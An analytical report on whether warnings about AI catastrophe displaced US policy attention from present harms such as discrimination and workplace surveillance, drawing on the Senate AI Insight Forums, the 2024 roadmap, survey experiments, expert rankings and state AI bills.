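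Industry had almost twice as many seats as unions and advocacy groups combined. The size of the gap depends on who counts as civil society. After six forums, Miller counted 44 people from industry and nearly forty from civil society, but the second figure included unions and think tanks as different as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation. Some of the people counted as industry were also critics of the industry. Margaret Mitchell, who had objected to the pause letter, attended the fourth forum as an employee of Hugging Face, and Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, attended as the head of a consultancy.

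The series focused more on present issues than on future catastrophe. Five forums, with 84 participants, dealt mainly with existing harms and disputes. They covered the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. One forum, with 17 participants, dealt with catastrophe. The other three were the general opening session and the forums on innovation and national security. Senators' attendance suggests the same emphasis. Besides the hosts, only two senators came to any part of the catastrophe forum, while eleven came to at least part of the two forums on elections and privacy.

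The industry's case for its products, more than warnings about AGI, may have crowded out present harms at the fourth forum. The sixteen participants had two hours to discuss discrimination, face recognition, hiring, housing, lending and medicine. Several of them told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the face recognition company Clearview AI, spoke for a notable amount of time, and that many representatives, particularly from financial institutions, talked mostly about AI's benefits. Dominique Harrison, a racial-equity consultant, wanted to say more about algorithms that discriminate in banking but ran out of time. Still, Schumer told the forum in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) that unchecked bias could do "very real harms" and that the federal government must help create guardrails against it.

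### The forum on doomsday scenarios

Schumer began the eighth forum by asking each participant to give, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)", the probability that AGI would end in disaster, and its optimistic counterpart, "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control over AI, put p(doom) in the double digits. Stuart Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that people were deciding what would happen, not forecasting the weather.

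Russell also noticed that several participants put p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. If he was right, the deflection argument doesn't fit that meeting, because the people with money at stake were denying the danger instead of playing it up. But Russell was a leading signatory of the pause letter and had his own view to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic, which critics often accuse of exploiting fear of extinction, also had representatives there, and Russell did not say how they had answered.

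In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer focused only on the long term and did not mention bias or jobs. He asked whether AI could surpass the smartest humans or help someone create a deadly new pathogen, and mentioned the push to build an AI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god". He said the aim was "not to cause panic", and asked participants to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons.

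Janet Haven was executive director of Data & Society, a nonprofit that researches the social effects of AI, and sat on the committee that advises the president on the technology. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) argued that dealing with AI's theoretical future risks "begins with addressing the ways AI is harming Americans now". She listed effects on jobs, water and energy use, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and abuses in policing. She called catastrophe a risk that was "important to take into account", but she wanted lawmakers to treat it as one of many risks from advanced technology, not as a special case needing its own kind of regulation.

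Haven wrote that twentieth-century politicians had been right to try to avert a nuclear apocalypse, because "clear evidence existed about what nuclear weapons do" to people, societies and the planet. She argued that no equivalent real-world evidence showed that AI's existential threat deserved lawmakers' "undivided attention". Her comparison holds for the weapons themselves but is weaker for a full nuclear war, which nobody had seen. Governments that negotiated limits on nuclear arms had to extrapolate from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They had a much better basis for doing so, because physicists had measured what one bomb could do and could work out the effects of a thousand, while in 2023 nobody could calculate in the same way how a chatbot might lead to human extinction.

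Haven's demand for evidence is harder to apply than it looks. She called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" by definition, and gave two examples of scenarios that belonged to thought experiments: an uncontrollable superintelligence, and a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The second is at least testable, as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed, though that attack was not on infrastructure such as a power grid. Haven also gave a counterexample herself when she noted that researchers had tested whether generative AI could create new poisons and bioweapons, and had learned from the results how such a model might threaten safety.

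Haven's objection also shifts within the statement. She first objected to focusing "exclusively, or even primarily" on hypothetical threats, and later to giving them undivided attention. The Senate was doing neither, since it had devoted one of its nine forums to catastrophic risk. Haven ranked present harms first but did not say how much attention a serious but unproven risk should get, which is the harder question. She also cited polls showing that most Americans worried about AI in hiring, health care and privacy, and argued that lawmakers should respond to those concerns before unverifiable risks. This is a good argument about representation, but the polls are little help in judging the size of a danger that most voters had only recently heard of.

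Haven's proposals conflicted less with the frontier-safety agenda than her ranking might suggest. She asked Congress to require rigorous testing, evaluation and reporting. She suggested that transparency about training data could help developers leave out information that might help someone make chemical weapons. She wanted the law to preserve the option of not using AI when a system proved unsafe or violated people's rights, and she recommended that option to people worried about extinction too. She also questioned the industry's idea of alignment, which usually means making a system behave as its developer intends, because a system can be perfectly aligned with a developer or government that has bad purposes. She therefore wanted Congress to require companies to consult the public about what AI is for.

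Okezue Bell attended for Fidutam, a civil-society group with more than 1,500 members. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* attacks the frontier-safety camp more sharply than anything Haven wrote. Bell accused adherents of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and analysis to decide how to do the most good, of concentrating money and effort on extinction risk. Bell argued that this diverted support from groups working on algorithmic injustice and drowned out underrepresented communities. The statement also accused some of the movement's prominent figures of ties to racism.

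But Bell thought Congress could work on near-term and long-term risks together, so it should reject the "false choice" created by infighting between the two camps. Bell did not ask senators to put present harms first. Fidutam had acted on this view by putting members of a Stanford AI alignment group on its task force and consulting the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, about preparing for AGI. It had also endorsed nearly thirty bipartisan bills.

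Bell and Haven agreed that work on present harms would help with future ones, and differed mainly on whether senators had to decide which to address first. Bell went too far in stating that ending biased predictive policing, mass surveillance and misinformation would "invariably" support AI aligned with human interests. A police department can scrap a biased program without anyone learning how to control a more capable system. Haven's argument is more persuasive because it relies on specific tools, such as testing before deployment, that could plausibly help with both present and future harms.

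In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer called for guardrails against both long-term dangers and more immediate ones, such as bias and false information. He also wanted the federal government to support alignment research. The contrast with his opening statement suggests that Haven, Bell and others had influenced him, though his staff may have written both texts in advance. According to the hosts' later summary of the forum, several participants had urged senators to keep working on existing harms.

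### The dispute over funded policy staff

Bell's complaint about money had been in the news for two months. In October 2023, Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows to work in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the story in Fortune, called the foundation's influence covert and noted its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico's sources feared that the network would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from more immediate rules for technology companies.

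Many of these fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit whose first funder was Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He called the arrangement the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon argues that lawmakers keep falling behind technology, as they did with social media and the gig economy, and need staff who understand it. So it trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to a profile in The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

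Both sides have a point. A free expert helps a busy office and may give it more capacity to write AI bills of every kind. But the funder has some influence over which kind of expertise the office gets. Most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, which are more useful for a bill on engineered pathogens than for one on tenant screening. No comparable foundation program for civil-rights lawyers came up in the dispute.

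The fellows were also few compared with the lobbyists. The number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets in Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. But a fellow inside a committee office can edit a draft that a lobbyist may never see, so these numbers alone don't show who had more influence. To show that the fellows displaced work on present harms, a critic would have to identify a bill on those harms that an office dropped or weakened after a fellow arrived. Politico's story raised a legitimate question about conflicts of interest, but it did not show that this had happened.

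### The fight over the AI Safety Institute's priorities

In March 2024 the critique reached the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops ways to measure and test technologies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given NIST a long list of AI tasks, and its new AI Safety Institute was responsible for many of them. NIST was short of money and facing budget cuts.

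Twenty-one organizations, including the ACLU, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Consumer Reports and Mozilla, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on March 18. The two contacts listed were from Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. The letter's central claim, as it appears in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future begins with how we address algorithmic* (2024), is almost identical to Haven's sentence from December. Data & Society said on its website that the signatories were responding to some in industry and government focusing on speculative existential risks.

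They accepted that novel risks warranted "some attention", but not "at the expense of" work on AI's existing effects. They wanted the AI Safety Institute to cover "more prosaic automated decision systems" as well as the most advanced models. They asked NIST to hire for all of its tasks and to study how people and institutions use AI systems, since purely technical tests can miss many problems. Like Haven, they argued that methods such as testing before deployment, impact assessment and continuous measurement apply to both kinds of risk.

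The displacement argument is stronger here than it was in the Senate. The Senate could hold one forum on catastrophe and another on hiring, but an agency that fills its last open position with a biosecurity specialist can't also hire someone to audit lending software. The signatories acknowledged that NIST might face "hard choices", but they praised its work so far and didn't name any project on present harms that it had abandoned. They warned about what could happen without showing that displacement had taken place.

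Groups that disagreed about what the institute should study could still agree that it needed a larger budget to hire more staff. In April, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and dozens of other organizations and companies signed a letter on the resources NIST needed for its AI work. The signers included the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Accountable Tech and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, all of which had signed the March letter. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk, also signed, as did Amazon.

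### The Senate roadmap

Before Schumer and the other hosts announced their conclusions, five organizations, including Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, asked them for a package of AI bills. Public Citizen's *Joint Letter to Sen. Schumer and Sen. Rounds on AI Guardrails* called for comprehensive guardrails, protections for workers, respect for civil rights, and measures on elections and misinformation. On May 15, 2024, the four senators published a 31-page policy "roadmap" instead of a package of bills.

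The roadmap's most definite target was for spending, although it could not appropriate the money itself. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible. The figure came from a national-security commission, which had proposed raising spending from $8 billion in fiscal 2024 to $16 billion the next year and $32 billion after that. The senators said everyone at the forum on innovation had agreed to at least those levels. Roll Call reported that Schumer said defense might receive a similar amount.

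On discrimination, the senators wrote that existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws must apply to AI, and that regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce them. They said committees should look for gaps in those laws and, "if necessary", place case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses. But the senators acknowledged only that "some have concerns" about disparate impact, and they asked committees to explore how AI affects parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". Their spending priorities included the export-control bureau and grants for local elections, but no civil-rights enforcement agency.

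The senators offered workers little more. They encouraged companies to consult unions, backed retraining legislation, and spoke well of a bill to measure how automation affects employment. Their workforce chapter did not mention surveillance, automated discipline or production quotas, although the president of the Communications Workers of America had asked at the third forum for a ban on abusive workplace surveillance.

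The senators gave more technical detail on catastrophic risk but proposed no binding rules there either. They asked companies to test their models and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They recommended that committees work out when the law should require an evaluation before release, and consider rules based on what a model can do. They also wanted committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. Finally, they suggested a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear secrets.

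Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted the word "bias" three times in the roadmap, twice in the appendix. By the same method, "AGI" appears six times, all in the chapter on national security. These counts are crude, but they fit with the senators' treatment of advanced AI as partly a matter of competition with China and other rivals. Roll Call reported that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks. The word "extinction" does not appear, but the introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios" and the appendix summarizes the disagreement over existential risk at the eighth forum.

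### Whom the critics blamed

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the roadmap from more than twenty experts and advocates. The civil-rights groups among them overwhelmingly blamed industry, though they would have had every reason to say so if catastrophe had displaced civil rights in the roadmap. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference thought that the focus on innovation and industry overshadowed real-world harms. Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected that the roadmap said little about discrimination while treating defense generously. Haven, who had warned in December that doomsday scenarios should not distract Congress, complained that the senators had ignored existing evidence and had called for "massive public investment to support the priorities of the tech industry".

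Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, was the only person who attacked the roadmap for its "apocalyptic" provisions. He disliked its ideas on export controls and classified AI, and wanted policymakers to concentrate on preserving innovation and empirical problems. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, praised the senators for avoiding "AI scaremongering". People who wanted less regulation could thus use the distraction critique, while its original supporters had found a more immediate opponent.

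Some advocates found things to praise. Access Now, a digital-rights group, welcomed the senators' support for a federal privacy law, and Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge thought it crucial that the senators had raised bias and discrimination at all, but both still wanted actual legislation.

A week after the roadmap, thirteen groups replied with a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It collects 206 sources on AI's harms under eleven headings, from racial justice, immigration and labor to competition, poverty and climate change. None of the headings concerns catastrophic risk. The AI Now Institute, Color of Change and the Electronic Privacy Information Center helped write the report, and Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker signed it. The contributors thought the process behind the roadmap had catered to corporations, so they saw no point in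 analyzing the result in depth. They wanted Congress to start over with the evidence they had collected and pass enforceable rules.

They blamed the tech industry's influence for what went wrong. They put the industry's share of forum participants at 41%, close to the 45% in the table above, and noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023. They also cited an estimate that Schumer had taken more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the sector. Some of their criticism of the forums was too sweeping. They complained that the fourth forum included no critics of police technology, but a labor leader there had answered Clearview's chief executive by pointing out that face recognition can unmask protesters.

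Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now went further and called the nine forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process. Theirs is a displacement argument in which the forums, rather than fear of AGI, used up the time. Their argument is plausible because Schumer controlled the Senate floor and had spent most of a year on consultation without bringing an AI bill to it. But he had justified the forums partly by how soon AI might transform the world, so the forecasts may have contributed indirectly to the delay.

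The evidence therefore suggests that industry promotion, more than concern about catastrophe, explains the roadmap's priorities. It is less clear that either one reduced action on civil-rights proposals. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a broad privacy bill with civil-rights provisions, cleared a House committee by a wide margin in 2022 but had died without a floor vote by the time of the pause letter and the forums. Party politics is another explanation. Overton suspected that the weak language on bias was a concession to win Republican support, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had taken part in the first forum, thought it unlikely that the group could have advanced specific legislation in an election year.

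Some bills on present harms did advance. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee sent the full Senate three bills on AI in elections, which Schumer had named as one of his highest priorities. The bills were meant partly to limit deepfakes in campaigns. To Overton, the roadmap implied that key senators considered deepfake ads against sitting politicians a greater threat than biased decisions about jobs, housing and loans.

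## Does hearing about catastrophe make people care less about present harms?

If warnings of AI catastrophe made voters less concerned about biased lending or faked videos, legislators would have less reason to act on those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a study by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading such warnings reduces people's concern about present harms.

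### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants from the research platform Prolific. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part more than once.

In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, the second about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

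Participants then rated statements about catastrophe, present harms and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment asked all three questions.

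The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by luck.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
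|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
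| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Six of the seven estimates show that concern increased, though only the increase in the first experiment is convincing after the adjustment.

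The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value is only narrowly above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so it is a weak reason to dismiss the result. The third experiment gives a better reason, because it was larger and found a slight increase. Its margin of error, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, includes a fall of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But the third experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out a larger effect in Britain.

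Participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, even though a catastrophe could mean human extinction. They may not have taken the impact question literally, which is a reason not to rely heavily on their answers as evidence for either side.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had previously accepted the distraction argument, responded to the results by admitting that he had been wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his admission, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. Narayanan distinguished effects on individual opinion, which the experiments measured, from effects on the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thought the evidence was against distraction in both cases. In his view, the AI safety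 and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

The same post calls the experiments "rather definitive" and argues that warnings of catastrophe seem to increase concern about present harms. That goes too far, because the third experiment did not clearly reproduce the increase found in the first. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

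### From survey answers to decisions

The experiments make it less likely that catastrophe warnings turn voters against efforts to address present harms, at least in the short term. But they measured the effect of five headlines, and voters have read such headlines for years.

Survey ratings are weaker evidence about legislators, mainly because participants don't have to choose between risks. A participant can give both extinction and hiring discrimination nine out of ten, but a committee chair with one free hearing day has to pick one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to the chair's decision, but their main test of the distraction hypothesis used the ratings. A chair also has to consider party leaders, donors and colleagues, and may respond to a famous scientist's warning differently from a survey participant.

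Hoes and Gilardi chose what each group would read, so their experiment could not test whether warnings about catastrophe might change which stories editors run. If an editor drops an investigation of tenant screening to make room for an interview about extinction, readers may care about tenant screening as much as before but never learn what the investigation would have reported. Similarly, a foundation with a fixed annual budget can worry equally about two problems but fund work on only one.

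A legislator who wants public support still has good reason to work on present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, which suggests that talking about extinction is a poor way for a politician to win votes. The study tested which messages might move people to act, so it doesn't show whether one message weakens another.

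### What AI experts rank highest

Lawmakers also rely on experts, whose priorities could affect legislation even if public opinion stayed the same. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

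For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts expected these five risks to be the most severe:

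| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition to develop and deploy AI | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order within the table means little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The list also spans both agendas. Dangerous capabilities and weapons belong mostly to the frontier-safety agenda, but false information is already doing harm, and people in both camps worry about concentration of power. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, even with practical, cost-effective safeguards. Those five include environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment, which critics of catastrophe talk have been asking lawmakers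 to work on.

The experts also named their top three concerns from the whole list, and no risk appeared in more than 26.8% of the answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by concentration of power, then disinformation and influence. These experts were therefore far from agreeing that extinction was the main problem.

The severity ranking partly reflects differences in who rated each risk, because 163 experts felt qualified to assess AI's lack of transparency and only 34 to assess environmental harm. Specialists in a danger may be inclined to consider it serious. A scale with a million deaths at the top also suits weapons better than discrimination, which can harm many people through individual decisions such as rejected job applications. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which risks would be easiest to reduce, which a committee choosing between bills would need to know.

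Their panel consisted of people who work on AI risk, and other AI researchers may be less worried. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers and answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI expertise, about a tenth of those invited. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, and a legislator could consistently do the same.

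### Do issues compete for a fixed space?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie gave a reason why priorities might shift even if nobody's opinions changed. They argued that institutions, like people, have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same subject.

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the broader process by which some problems reach public debate and official action while others, which may be just as serious, do not. In a classic study of the 1968 presidential election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the issues undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered important were the same ones the news media had emphasized.

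In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that every public arena, such as a newspaper or a congressional committee, has room for a limited number of problems, so problems compete for attention. In 1992 Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, in which one issue gains public attention at the expense of others. If AI topics compete this way, discussion of extinction could crowd out discussion of hiring discrimination even though people still care about both.

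John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the federal agenda describes how one issue can help another. A crisis or a change in public mood can open a "policy window", and advocates with related proposals hurry to get them passed before the window closes. Amba Kak used the phrase "policy window" about the extinction warnings of September 2026. Passing one reform can also make a similar one easier to pass. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, which gave supporters of trucking deregulation a precedent and a strategy, and it deregulated trucking in 1980.

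Both theories can be right if attention to one AI topic increases attention to the others, while AI as a whole takes hearing days from housing or transportation.

### Signs of competition since 2023

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, looked for evidence that existential risk and present harms compete in search traffic, grants, social media and policy. He used Google data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by 0.2, though that could be chance. Searches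 for copyright fell by 0.3 and for AI ethics by 0.1.

Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The estimates are valid only if no unmeasured event influenced both kinds of search, and Grunewald acknowledged that this condition was unlikely to hold.

The groups most critical of catastrophe warnings were plainly not running out of money because of them. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions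 may predate the warnings.

Grunewald also found that prominent AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of extinction coverage. He counted Britain's AI Safety Summit as some evidence for the distraction argument, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. He gave the summit less weight than Biden's executive order, since an international summit has an obvious reason to choose risks that cross borders.

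A more recent paper, *From paperclips to bombs*, analyzed posts on LessWrong, an internet forum long concerned with AI and human extinction. After ChatGPT's release, discussion there shifted toward more tangible risks, and most writers covered the full range of risks instead of splitting into camps focused on different ones. Some of those tangible risks may belong to the frontier-safety agenda, so the shift doesn't show that the forum took up present harms such as hiring discrimination.

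News coverage varies too much to support a single conclusion. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% concerned helpful or positive uses of AI and many warned of "impending dangers". *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used a statistical model to sort articles into 18 topics, then kept a topic if at least five of its twenty most typical articles described potential harm from AI. The topics it kept covered privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Neither discrimination nor loss of control is among them, so the financial press may be giving both less attention than other concerns.

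The most relevant study of Congress is Leach (2026), *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which analyzes six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one at which Dario Amodei testified. Leach grouped passages of testimony by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators largely adopted: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were defending American values by building it. Leach argues that these beliefs, especially the promise of future benefits, pushed current harms aside. If Leach is right, speculation about the future did distract senators, but much of it was about promised benefits such as curing cancer and stopping climate change.

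One of Leach's examples is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach takes this as a sign that belief in inevitability had ruled out serious limits. That understates what Blumenthal was willing to do, since he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed in September 2023 requiring licenses for developers of the most advanced models.

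Leach was looking for industry influence and did not measure how much time each subject received, so the analysis can't show what share of the hearings went to catastrophe. The topics and witnesses are firmer evidence. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, both present concerns. None of the 21 witnesses on Leach's list represented a union or a civil-rights group. Warnings of extinction don't easily explain the absence of these groups, since they were missing even from the hearings on present concerns.

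### Shares and totals: an invented example

Suppose someone did count hearings by subject. The figures below are invented, but they show how the same record could support opposite conclusions.

| Hearings per year (invented) | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| All AI hearings | 10 | 30 |
| On present harms | 8 | 18 |
| On other AI subjects | 2 | 12 |
| Present harms as a share of the total | 80% | 60% |

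The number of hearings on present harms more than doubled, but their share fell from 80% to 60% because hearings on other subjects grew sixfold. A critic of the warnings could cite the falling share, and a defender could cite the rising number. The share can't prove displacement, because it can fall without lawmakers cancelling any hearing on a present harm such as unfair lending.

A stronger argument for the critic is that ChatGPT and a series of scandals might have raised the number of present-harms hearings to 22 without any talk of extinction. In that case, the warnings prevented four hearings, even though the number rose by ten, to 18. But without the warnings the number might have reached only 12, in which case they added six. The table is compatible with either possibility.

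To choose between them, a researcher would need a second legislature that saw the same products and scandals but heard few warnings of catastrophe. The number of present-harms hearings in the two legislatures should also have changed in similar ways in earlier years, so that they would probably have kept doing so without the warnings. If hearings rose from 8 to 22 in the second legislature but only from 8 to 18 in the first, that would be good evidence that the warnings had slowed the increase. The researcher would need the same comparison to show that warnings had caused a fall in hearings.

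A legislature that hasn't heard the warnings about AI is hard to find, because they reach the whole country. A researcher could compare committees whose chairs took up the warnings with similar committees whose chairs did not, though the chairs might have had different priorities anyway. It would also help to know what the twenty additional hearings replaced. If they replaced hearings on ordinary housing discrimination, civil-rights groups could be worse off even though hearings on AI bias increased.

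The researcher would also have to define the categories carefully, because eighteen hearings on deepfakes of politicians would count as hearings on present harms but do nothing for a rejected job applicant. A committee could also hold all eighteen and then spend its drafting time on a frontier-safety bill, so the researcher would have to make the same comparison for drafts, amendments and enacted laws.

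## Did state bills on discrimination and work lose ground to frontier-safety bills?

State legislatures have considered both kinds of bill since 2024, sometimes in the same weeks, so if frontier-safety bills are displacing the others, that should be easier to detect there than in Congress. The table shows what happened to nine prominent bills up to early December 2026. In these bills, a "deployer" is the employer, lender or other organization that uses an AI system, and a "developer" is the company that built it.

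| Agenda | Bill | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and deployers take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Signed May 2024, later delayed; replaced May 2026 before taking effect |
| | California AB 2930 (2024) | Assess decision systems for bias; notify people affected | Died in the Senate, August 2024 |
| | Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems | Vetoed March 2025 |
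| | California SB 7 (2025) | Tell workers about automated systems; human review of firing and discipline | Vetoed October 2025; narrower SB 947 signed September 2026 |
| | California AB 1018 (2025–26) | Notice, correction and appeal for automated decisions | Died in the Senate, August 2026 |
| Frontier safety | California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocols, ability to shut models down, liability | Vetoed September 2024 |
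| | California SB 53 (2025) | Publish safety frameworks; report serious incidents | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| | New York RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to SB 53 | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 2027 |
| | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (2026) | Yearly outside audits | Signed 2026 |

The Illinois audit requirement comes from a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

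By a simple count, the present-harms bills did far worse. None of the five has taken effect in its original form, while three of the four frontier-safety bills are now law. Displacement could explain this result, but the present-harms bills may also have been harder to pass for other reasons. The count also misses some progress. California's privacy regulators have written rules on automated decisions that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

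### What Colorado gave up

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A deployer could earn a legal presumption that it had done so by taking steps that included running a risk-management program, completing an impact assessment and reviewing the system every year. The required steps also included giving consumers notice, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible, and telling the attorney general within 90 days if the deployer discovered that the system had discriminated. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

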